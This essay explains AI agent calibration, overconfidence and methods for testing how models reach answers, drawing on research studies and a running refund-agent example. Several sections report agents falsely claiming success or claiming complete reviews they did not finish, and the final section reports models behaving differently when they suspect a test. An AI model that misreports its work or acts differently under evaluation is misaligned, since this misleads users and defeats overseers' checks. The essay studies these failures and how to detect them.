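If models handle unfamiliar cases by using general methods, they should succeed without a close example as long as they can perceive the situation, obtain the facts they need and keep track of their work. Fixing a problem with one of these should then raise a model's score sharply, as happened when ARC Prize preserved GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. The bug descriptions had a similar effect, although fixing a described bug is familiar work for a coding agent. Astra's behaviour in the games also fits this explanation. In a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat and moving patrols,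 and compared its predictions with what happened. The mathematical proofs are further evidence, since they required combining known techniques in a way that specialists had missed for decades.

OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-3 could have jumped between July and September because the company trained GPT-6 on similar games, or because the new model was better at working out rules in general. ARC Prize observes that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. A modest improvement in understanding could therefore produce a large jump in score.

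The evidence suggests that the strongest models apply general methods to unfamiliar cases in tasks where they can check their own work. A proof checker rejects a false step, a game responds to every move, and an agent can test a physics calculation numerically. A refund agent may get no such feedback when it misjudges a product recall, so success in mathematics is weaker evidence that it will handle unfamiliar refund requests well.

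The two explanations can also both be true, because broad training may be how a model learns general methods. Telling them apart would require problems that are equally hard for people but increasingly far from the model's training. TheoPhysEval is a starting point, because many of its problems are related to published calculations. A researcher could give a model the published calculation, the version with changed parameters and a third version that needs a different method, after checking that experts find all three about equally difficult. A steady fall in accuracy from the first to the third would support the wide-coverage explanation. However, only the developer could say for certain how far each version was from the training data.

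## Why does an agent answer with confidence when it is out of its depth?

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Suppose the refund agent decides 100 covered tickets with 90% confidence and gets 88 right. It also decides 100 uncovered tickets with 90% confidence, but gets only 55 right. Its confidence is 2 percentage points too high on the covered tickets and 35 points too high on the uncovered ones.

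Overall accuracy can hide an agent's overconfidence on uncovered tickets. If 8% of tickets are uncovered, in line with the Good–Turing estimate for the shop's log, the agent gets about 85% right overall and looks only slightly overconfident. If a builder replaced every "90%" with "85%", the agent's stated confidence would be correct on average but still 30 points too high for the uncovered tickets.

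Confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An agent that gets 60% of tickets right and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its confidence to decide which tickets to check. Researchers measure this separation with a score called AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

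### Probabilities that only compare the options

A simple refund classifier would give each option a score and convert the scores into probabilities:

probability of approving = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eʳ),

where a is the score for approving and r is the score for refusing. Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 10 and 5 give a 99.3% probability of approving, and so do scores of −5 and −10, even if the second pair means that neither option fits the ticket.

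*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a network can become more confident as its input gets further from the training data. A ReLU network, a common type of neural network, divides its possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the score it gives each option changes at a constant rate. An input that moves away from the training data in a fixed direction eventually stays in one region. Unless two options' scores change in exactly the same way, the gap between the leading option and the rest then almost always keeps growing, and the leading option's probability approaches 100%. For example, if there are two options and the gap between their scores starts at 0 and grows by 1 for each unit of distance, the leading option's probability is 73% at a distance of 1 and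 99.995% at a distance of 10.

Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to soften overconfident probabilities, doesn't solve the problem because the gap between scores still grows without limit as inputs get farther from the training data. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, since these distant inputs get high confidence. Networks that score an input by its distance from the training examples instead give every option about the same probability when the input is far from the data.

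The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values have fixed limits, or to today's language models, which have a different structure. Still, Hein and colleagues found the same overconfidence in image classifiers, and reduced it by training them to give every class equal probability when shown images of noise. This also lowered their confidence on unrelated real images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class that in effect means "none of these", and proves that this keeps confidence in the original classes from growing arbitrarily high.

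A language model can always write "none of these", an option the classifier lacked. But its word probabilities only compare possible continuations, and it generates a phrase such as "I am 90% sure" the same way it generates any other text. Whether the model uses such phrases well depends on its training.

### Few examples of stopping

An agent that trains only on completed tasks gets little practice at stopping. In the OpenAgent study, a model trained only on successful runs almost never refused impossible questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) observes that agent benchmarks measure completion and that tool-use benchmarks rarely reward stopping. It tests whether agents stop when a legitimate task becomes impossible, unjustified or harmful partway through.

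*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) examines 900 records of three open models working with files, spreadsheets and databases. Some models guessed how a database was organised when they could have checked. When something they needed was missing, they sometimes substituted a plausible alternative. A refund agent that did this might refund an order for a similar kettle because it couldn't find the order for the recalled one.

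### Facts that appear once in training

Errors would arise even if a model trained on text with no mistakes in it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show this by turning a text generator into a classifier. The classifier accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold, and rejects it otherwise. They then test it on a half-and-half mix of valid statements and random errors, and prove that

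generator's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − (valid statements ÷ false ones) − δ.

The last term, δ, measures a weak form of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their share of the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. The ratio of valid to false statements is also small for a question about someone's birthday, which has 364 wrong answers. A model that can't tell valid from false must therefore generate many false statements.

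Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. For these, Kalai and colleagues prove a further limit, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2 ÷ E − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the number of questions answered exactly once, divided by N, and E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If s is 20% for birthdays, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the limit is about 18%. With only a million examples, the third term is larger and the limit falls to about 8%.

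The share s of facts that appear only once in the training text matters because, as in the Good–Turing estimate, it indicates how many facts never appear at all. A calibrated model names birthdays about as often as its training text does. If the text never gave a person's birthday, the model has to spread its probability over all possible dates, so any date it names will almost certainly be wrong.

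The result covers pretraining, and later training can teach a model to say "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of this work, points out that such errors are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. A refund agent may be unable to derive a shop's recall policy from other shops' policies, so if the shop has never published one, the agent should ask.

### Grading that rewards guesses

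Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. They argue that developers use such scores to choose models and training methods, and so keep selecting for guessing.

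They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t).

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p − t, so answering pays only when p is above t.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for an answer with a 60% chance of being right |
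|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 short factual questions. The models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, so they could partly distinguish doubtful answers from reliable ones, but they still answered too often. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question.

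These results show that the models were overconfident, but they don't show that grading caused it, because the researchers changed the instructions and the scoring without changing the models' training. The researchers acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold in practice. A shop could state one for its refund agent, since it knows roughly what a wrong refund costs.

### False reports of success

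An agent that fails may report success in the same words as one that succeeds. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 runs by eight models on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In the simulated shop, agents ended 47% of their failed runs by claiming success, for example by saying they had submitted a return when none existed. The share was 45% for the simulated airline. Across models, it ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to argue in its written reasoning that an action must have worked instead of checking.

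Advani identified these claims by searching for phrases such as "successfully", and people who checked a sample of 200 agreed with the labels 91.5% of the time. In a second benchmark, AppWorld, agents record "success" or "fail" in a database, so their claims don't have to be inferred from their wording. They recorded "success" in 75.8% of the failed runs that had such a record. That figure comes from older models and covers only the two agent designs that sometimes recorded "fail".

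Companies often use another language model to judge whether an agent succeeded. Advani tested five judges with five kinds of prompt on τ²-bench, and the best combination had an AUROC of only 0.64 for telling false successes from real ones. Giving judges the full task specification didn't raise the best result. The judges relied on confident language and rated false claims of success as more complete than admissions of failure. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may be better at this.

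In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, agents claimed success in only 3% of failures. The simulated customer in these tasks could check the result, for example on their own device. Advani suggests that this made false claims less likely, but the telecom tasks differ from the others in many other ways.

### Unfinished work reported as finished

Stronger and newer agents also misreport their work, as the coding agents in AgentSWE did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files. The tasks were feasible, and all the files fitted in the models' context. The study counted a file as covered if the agent had seen at least one line unique to that file.

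Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The final report was misleading in 80.4% of the incomplete runs. It falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of them and didn't mention the gap in 27.5%. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. The table shows how often the agents missed them.

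| Coverage and report | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Covered every file | 32.4% |
| Missed files but claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 42.0% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 76.8% |

The agents that admitted the gap missed the most defects, but their users knew that somebody still had to check the remaining files. Many of these runs came from a review of mathematical proofs, where defects were harder to find.

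Each agent had a record of what it had opened, so lack of knowledge can't explain the false reports. Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders in training may have rewarded reports that looked complete. The false reports may also be a form of goal misgeneralisation, like the CoinRun agent's habit of running to the right. If models in training always did the work they reported, they would have earned the same reward whether their goal was to finish the task or to say that it was finished.

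OpenAI tried to reduce false claims in an earlier model, o3, by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Even so, 93.6% of the incomplete reviews from the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading. Training on impossible tasks may therefore not carry over to tasks that are merely long.

The percentages don't apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues designed the five tasks to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents raised coverage, but most of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading.

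### Predicting success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents know when they will fail. Three models attempted 100 difficult programming tasks. A fresh copy of the same model then estimated the chance of success, either from the task alone or after seeing the finished code. It could read files but not run tests. In a third version, the prompt told it to look for bugs before estimating.

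| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the attempt | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Seeing the code didn't help the models tell successes from failures. The AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.64 before the attempt and between 0.51 and 0.58 after it. In one task, a model first gave a 45% chance of success because it didn't know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a plausible but wrong patch, it gave 82%.

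Looking for bugs made the estimates more realistic, but it lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates equally for good and bad patches. A simple statistical correction made that model's original estimates almost perfectly calibrated without any search for bugs. But with an AUROC of 0.58, the corrected estimates must have stayed close to 35% for most tasks, so they would be little help in choosing which patches to review.

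*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that models were much better at judging their own answers in research tasks, where five open models searched the web to answer difficult questions. The confidence they stated at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85. One likely reason for the difference is that an agent can check a name it has found against each clue in the question, whereas Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers had to judge code without running it.

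Halfway through a run, no confidence measure had an average AUROC above 0.60. On one set of questions, agents abandoned one line of search for another at least once in 87% of runs, so early confidence often concerned a search that the agent later dropped. Li, Yu and colleagues recommend checking confidence at the end of the run and starting again if it is low. That works for a web search, but an agent that handles refunds may have already sent the money.

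Training can improve early estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a 7-billion-parameter agent state its confidence c at each step, and gave it a reward of

1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the whole attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent does best on average by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 30%, a stated confidence of 30% earns 0.79 on average, and 90% earns only 0.43.

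In ALFWorld's simulated household, this cut the average gap between confidence and success from 42 percentage points to under 12, without reducing the agent's success rate. The agent learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at telling which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. The first ability is more useful for deciding whether to hand over a ticket. However, the agents were trained and tested in the same environments, so the results don't show whether their confidence would stay accurate in a new one.

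Models have some knowledge of their limits, but their stated confidence is a poor guide to those limits unless somebody adjusts it. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that confidence scores can help rank cases, but builders shouldn't read them as probabilities without recalibration. Agents may also be poor at judging when others know less than they do. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents could answer astronomy questions themselves or use a weaker specialist model, and they rarely declined to use it.

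### Detecting unfamiliar cases while the agent works

A builder can also add a check that doesn't rely on the agent's self-assessment, such as one that measures how far a new ticket is from familiar ones. A neural network converts each ticket into a representation, a list of numbers that is similar for similar tickets. Software then flags a new ticket if its distance from the nearest covered tickets exceeds a threshold. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes similar thresholds for image classifiers.

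A request's distance from familiar cases is easy to compute, but it may measure the wrong thing. A request to return a recalled kettle can read like any other kettle return, so it would seem familiar, while a routine return written in an unusual dialect might be flagged. Distance also can't reveal a policy change, because the tickets stay the same.

Another check is to run the agent more than once and look for disagreement. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer a question twice, asked it whether the two answers were consistent, and had it abstain if they weren't. The table shows the effect on all 4,326 questions. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

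| Model | Right: one answer | Right: with check | Wrong: one answer | Wrong: with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed two to four wrong answers for every right one it removed, and it required two extra calls to the model. In the web-research study, Li, Yu and colleagues compared eight full runs of each task. Disagreement between the runs predicted failure well, with an AUROC of about 0.8 for the best measures, but the final confidence from a single run usually predicted it better and required one run instead of eight.

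Disagreement among an agent's answers can't reveal an error that it makes every time. A refund agent that has learned the photo rule will deny the same damaged item on every attempt. Repeated sampling would catch few of GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes on Humanity's First Exam, because the model made most of them every time. Asking different models may not help either. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, all three models agreed before 87% of the attempts on whether the attempt would succeed, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

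The most direct check is to compare the agent's claims with the system's records. When the agent says it has issued a refund, software can look for the payment. Smyth and colleagues similarly compared each claim that a review was complete with the files the agent had opened. Such a check raises few false alarms, but it doesn't show whether the decision was right. If the agent refunds the wrong customer and reports it accurately, its report will still match the records.

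Where no such record is available, a simple program may still recognise suspicious runs. Advani trained one on word patterns in agents' conversations, and it had an AUROC of 0.83 on new tasks. When it flagged a tenth of all conversations, it found 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were false alarms. At those rates, a shop with 10,000 conversations and 700 false successes would review 1,000 conversations, find about 500 false successes and miss about 200.

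The paper's claim that the program found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge rests on an unfair comparison. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the program's test set and nearly half of the judge's, so flagging a tenth of the judge's set could find at most about a fifth of the false successes in it. The program still has the higher AUROC, 0.83 to 0.64, and that measure doesn't depend on the mix of cases.

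The program also does worse on cases its own training did not cover. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting raised the AUROC to about 0.8. A shop that moves its agent to a new kind of work would have to collect such examples just when it most needs a reliable monitor.

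### When to pass a case to a person

Every check has a threshold, and lowering it catches more cases that the agent's training and prompts did not cover but interrupts more ordinary work. Suppose 800 of the shop's next 10,000 tickets are cases that were not covered.

| Uncovered tickets found | Covered tickets flagged by mistake | Tickets passed to staff | Staff time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
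| 80% | 5% | 640 + 460 = 1,100 | 183 hours |
| 95% | 20% | 760 + 1,840 = 2,600 | 433 hours |

The stricter setting finds another 120 uncovered tickets but takes another 250 hours, or about two hours per additional ticket. That may be worthwhile for medical devices but not for kettles.

The agent's confidence can also set the threshold if it is accurate. Suppose a wrong decision costs $30 on average, and a person can decide a ticket correctly for $5. The agent should act alone when

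(1 − chance of being right) × $30 < $5,

which means when its chance of being right is above 83%. The agent from the start of this section states 90% on every ticket, so it always acts. On covered tickets, 12% of its decisions are wrong, at an average cost of $3.60 per ticket, and acting is the right choice. On uncovered tickets, 45% are wrong, at an average cost of $13.50, and it should have asked. No threshold on its stated confidence can separate the two groups, so the shop needs another signal, such as a search of the manufacturer's recall notices before each refund.

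## How can a test show that an answer was reached by the claimed route?

A refund agent can decide every ordinary ticket correctly while following the photo rule. A good score therefore does little to support a mechanism claim, a claim about how the agent reaches its answers, such as "It approves these refunds because the items are damaged." Psychologists in Berlin had the same problem in 1904 with a horse called Clever Hans.

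Hans was a horse that answered questions by tapping a hoof. He appeared to add, read and work out the day of the week for a given date, and a commission of experts found no trickery by his owner, Wilhelm von Osten. In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse with questions whose answers the questioner did not know. For sums, Pfungst and von Osten each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so neither man knew the total. Pfungst compared the results with those from questions whose answers the questioner knew.

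| Task | Right when the questioner did not know | Right when the questioner knew |
|---|---|---|
| Read a number on a card | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Add two numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Find a written word | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |

A horse that could read or add would have done about equally well in both columns. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans got 89% of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 6% of 35 when he could not. He wore the blinders both times, so discomfort from them did not explain the failures.

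Hans was watching for a movement. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and when the count reached the right number they jerked their heads up without knowing it. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. When he asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but did not move until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such tests gave similar results.

Some of the trials could easily have misled Pfungst. Hans got 4 of 14 calendar questions right, but his keeper was standing nearby and knew those four answers. Von Osten believed that Hans could hear him silently repeating the question, and had tested this himself. When he blocked the sound, 95% of the answers were wrong, and when he let it through, all were right. Pfungst repeated the experiments and got right answers with the sound blocked. He attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion, since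 von Osten had known which trials ought to fail.

### How far a pass should move belief

Hans's public performances could not settle the matter, because a horse that watched the questioner would have passed them as easily as a horse that could count. A result supports a mechanism claim only if a rival mechanism would probably have produced a different result. In numbers,

odds after the test = odds before × (chance of the result under the claimed mechanism ÷ chance under the rival).

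Suppose a builder thinks the refund agent is equally likely to follow the damage rule or the photo rule. On an ordinary ticket, the damage rule gives the right answer 95% of the time and the photo rule 90%. If the agent gets one such ticket right, the probability that it follows the damage rule is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or 51%. The builder then tries a counterfactual test, which changes the one fact that should decide the answer and checks that the answer changes with it. An agent following the damage rule passes this test 90% of the time, and one following the photo rule passes 10% of the time.

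| Test | Probability of the damage rule after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ticket | 51% | 33% |
| Counterfactual test | 90% | 10% |

Even if each ticket counted as independent evidence, the agent would need to pass 41 ordinary tickets in a row to raise the builder's confidence as much as one counterfactual pass would. A more doubtful builder, who starts by giving the damage rule a 10% probability, would reach only 50% after one counterfactual pass.

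The calculation covers only the mechanisms the builder has thought of. Suppose the agent might instead approve any ticket that contains the word "broken", and that this rule also passes the counterfactual test 90% of the time, because the edit happens to remove the word. If all three rules start out equally likely, a pass raises the probability of the damage rule to only 47%.

To measure how often a suspected shortcut would pass, builders can write the photo rule as a one-line program and run it on the test. If the program scores nearly as well as the agent, the agent's score doesn't show whether it used the photo rule or the claimed route.

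### Removing the evidence

An ablation removes one input or component to see whether the result depends on it. To test whether an answer was reached by the claimed route, a builder removes the information that route needs, leaves everything else in place, and compares the new score with the original score and with chance. Ma and colleagues ablated software by replacing library functions with ones that do nothing.

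*TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to reasoning about causes. Its problems describe small machines with fully known rules. One machine is a bot that handles proposed changes to a program and sends a change ahead to review if the tests pass and a reviewer approves. In a simulation task, the model gets the rules and a series of inputs and has to say what the machine does at each step. In a cause-finding task, the model also sees what the machine did and has to name the inputs that were necessary for a given output. To do this, it has to work out whether the output would have been different if an input had been different.

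DeepSeek R1 got 96.0% of simulation steps right but only 32.1% of the cause-finding steps in which some input mattered. To find out how models produced their answers, the researchers hid half and then three-quarters of the table of rules. The table below shows the percentage of steps each model got right.

| Model | Simulation: full table | Simulation: a quarter visible | Causes: full table | Causes: a quarter visible |
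|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on these problems | 59.8 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning | 79.5 | 31.8 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | 66.9 | 28.8 | 24.2 | 24.6 |

The models needed the rules to simulate a machine, but their cause-finding scores hardly changed, so Holzer and colleagues conclude that the models had not been using the rules to test alternatives. Without reasoning, DeepSeek V3.2 copied out the full condition attached to a rule on at least 70% of these steps, however much of the table it could see.

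The conclusion is too strong for the model with reasoning. All the cause-finding scores in the table were low to begin with, so they had little room to fall. When Holzer and colleagues also counted steps in which no input mattered, that model's score fell from 71.8% to 46.4%, which suggests it did use the rules to recognise some of those steps.

The same design suits medical questions that come with a scan. Suppose a model answers 70% of them correctly, and 50% after a tester deletes the scans. With five options per question, guessing would give 20%, so the model can get many answers from the text alone. Some of those answers may be legitimate, since a patient's age and symptoms can point to a diagnosis. Giving doctors the same questions without scans would show how many. Scoring 50% without scans also doesn't prove that the model ignores a scan when it has one.

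A test that takes away a source of information has to take it away completely. Pfungst first used small blinders that Hans could sometimes see around, before switching to larger ones. With the small blinders, Hans got 24% of answers right when he definitely could not see the questioner and 72% when it was unclear whether he could. Von Osten counted the unclear trials as unseen, which would have put the score at about 53% and made it look as if the horse didn't need to see anyone. A builder who deletes a photo but leaves its caption makes the same mistake, because the caption can still reveal what was in the photo.

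If the agent scores just as well after all the evidence is removed, it has some other way to reach the answer. If its score drops sharply, the agent needed the evidence but may have used it badly. For example, an agent that follows the photo rule will also fail when a builder removes the photos.

### Changing the deciding fact

A counterfactual test keeps the evidence in place but changes its content. The test builder takes a real ticket, changes the one fact that should determine the outcome, keeps the rest as close to the original as possible, and gives the agent both versions. The agent passes only if it gets both right, because otherwise an agent that refuses everything would pass half the time.

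Two edited tickets that separate damage from photos are enough to distinguish all four rules that fitted the original training tickets.

| Rule | Damaged item, no photo | Undamaged item, photo |
|---|---|---|
| Approve if damaged | Approve | Refuse |
| Approve if damaged or with a photo | Approve | Approve |
| Approve if damaged and with a photo | Refuse | Refuse |
| Approve if with a photo | Refuse | Approve |

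Pfungst's fourteen taps worked in the same way, because following the movement gave a different answer from doing the sum. Lv and colleagues ran a modern version of this test by changing the adult discount multiplier. The model trained with reinforcement learning was as accurate as before, so it was evidently using the new multiplier. The model trained on example answers became less accurate, as you would expect if it sometimes still applied the old one.

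This design can detect rules that ignore the deciding fact, including recalling the original answer, but not rules that rely on something else the edit changed. For example, if the builder changes "arrived broken" to "arrived intact", an agent that only checks for the word "broken" will pass. The builder can prevent this by wording the change in several ways, including "I expected it to arrive broken, but it's fine".

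### Taking away the right answer

On a multiple-choice test, a model can succeed by picking the option it most strongly associates with the question. To test for this, the examiner replaces the right option with "none of the others", which then becomes the right answer. A model that works out the answer should choose "none of the others" because its answer is no longer listed, while one that relies on association will tend to choose the most familiar option left.

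A model could also learn to choose "none of the others" whenever it appears. The examiner can catch this by adding questions where the phrase replaces a wrong option and the original answer is still right.

A lower score on the altered questions doesn't always mean that the model was matching patterns, because the model now has to be sure that every remaining option is wrong. Before, it only had to pick the best one. If a model correctly rejects each of three wrong options 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will reject all three only 73% of the time. A high score also leaves some doubt about the route, since the model may have eliminated the wrong options without working out the right answer.

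An agent is in the same situation when its usual action is unavailable, as with the impossible questions that Lv and colleagues used. A builder could disable the refund tool, add an option to hand the ticket to a person, and see whether the agent hands it over.

### Renaming what should not matter

In the next design, the builder changes details that should not affect the answer and checks whether it stays the same. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from well-known open-source projects. The code and its fixes are public, so a coding agent might recognise a project instead of working out what is wrong with it.

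Chen and colleagues disguised each project in four ways. They reworded the bug report, renamed the project's files, classes and functions, reordered the definitions within files, and rewrote code near the bug so that it looked different but behaved the same. They kept a reordered or rewritten version only if the tests that had passed before still passed and the bug was still there. The table shows the percentage of bugs fixed.

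| Model | Original projects | Renaming only | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 40.4 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 36.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | – | 42.3 |

Gemini had the largest drop, 14.4 points, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 bugs with the strongest signs of leakage. Rewording the bug report made almost no difference to the other three models, while renaming had the largest effect of any single change. The agents also had to search much more. One agent took 37 actions to find and fix a bug in the original project and 217 to reach the same fix in the disguised one.

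Familiar names therefore account for part of these scores, but most of the successes remained after renaming. It is less clear why the names helped, because renaming removes two possible advantages at once. A model might remember the fix for a particular bug, which would make the score misleading, or it might know a popular project well, as an experienced developer does.

The disguise may also make the code harder for anyone to understand. One of the paper's examples replaces the class name "QuerySet", which describes a set of database queries, with "LedgerSuite", which describes nothing in particular. To check whether the disguise made the tasks harder in themselves, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 bugs reported after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model fixed 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise. It needed only 8% more actions on the disguised versions, compared with 76%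 more on the older bugs.

This is a good control, but a small one. On the older bugs, the disguise reduced GPT-5.4-mini's successes by about a quarter. The same proportional loss on the new bugs would have been only four or five fixes, which chance could hide. The control also covered only one model.

### Testing for recall

A recall test asks for an answer while withholding the material needed to work it out. Chen and colleagues gave models the identifier of a SWE-bench bug and a small part of its description, then revealed more of the description round by round. The models could not see the code, the fix or the tests. After each round, human experts checked the reply for specific details that were not in the prompt. For every model, the experts found clear signs of leakage in more than 65% of the tasks. In more than 18%, the model reproduced details of the actual fix or its tests.

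A failed recall test is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a model may recognise something that it cannot recite. A successful test shows that the model remembers the answer, but not that it relied on that memory. An agent might remember a fix and still find the bug by reading the code.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, ran experiments on smaller language models to explain what their individual components do. When the researchers compared its explanations with those in six published analyses, the agent seemed to do nearly as well as the human experts.

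One of those analyses concerns how a small model identifies who receives the drink when John, who is at the store with Mary, gives one away. When the researchers asked Claude about it directly, Claude listed the components and their functions without running any experiments. While working on the task, however, Claude had never mentioned recognising it. Most of its explanations avoided the published terms, and they did not match the published findings perfectly, so its work gave little sign that it already had the answer.

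To see whether the agent depended on this memory, the researchers corrupted its experimental results. They gave it

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result,

where α runs from 0, for the real results, to 1, for results that have been completely shuffled. An agent working from memory alone would do equally well at every level. This agent's accuracy fell substantially once α passed 0.7, so memory alone cannot explain its success.

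Below that level, accuracy barely changed. The agent may have filled the gaps from memory, or it may have seen the real pattern through the noise, since half of the signal remains when α is 0.5. Haklay and colleagues also found that Claude could guess a plausible explanation for another published task that it did not recall outright. A builder can rule out recall by using a new case, but the agent may still guess correctly if only a few answers are plausible.

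### Side effects and backup routes

Every edit risks changing something besides its target. Holzer and colleagues turned one of their cause-finding problems into a story and supplied all the information needed to solve it. Accuracy fell from 7 out of 8 to 3 out of 8. The story gave identical outputs different names, which hid that they were the same. With numbers this small, chance could explain some of the drop, but a tester who saw only the lower score might have blamed the model's reasoning.

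Pfungst's trials suggest adding a control that causes the same disruption but leaves the thing under test in place. For the refund agent, a builder can delete a sentence about damage from one copy of a ticket and a sentence of similar length about delivery from another. If both deletions lower the score equally, the loss of the information about damage does not explain the drop. Clerks can also decide the edited tickets themselves. If they find a ticket confusing, the agent's failure on it is only weak evidence about the agent.

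The opposite problem arises when an edit has no effect because the agent has another source of the same information. For example, a customer might describe a cracked kettle and attach a photo of the crack.

| What the agent receives | Correct approvals |
|---|---|
| Description and photo | 96% |
| Photo only | 94% |
| Description only | 95% |
| Neither | 8% |

A builder who removed one source at a time would conclude that the agent used neither. Only the last row shows that it relies on them together. When there are many possible sources of evidence, builders usually have to choose which combinations to remove.

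### Models that recognise a test

All these designs assume that the agent behaves the same way in a test as it does at work. But an agent might follow the damage rule when it suspects a test and the photo rule otherwise. It would pass the tests it recognises as often as an agent that always follows the damage rule. The two chances in the odds formula would then be equal, so passing more of these tests would not show which kind of agent was being tested.

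The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Strong models also seem to act on suspicions of being tested. In 43% of transcripts, Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in the model's internal activity that suspicion of a test had shaped a particular choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the published results don't make clear how much the suspicion changed the model's behavior, or whether it made the behavior better or worse.

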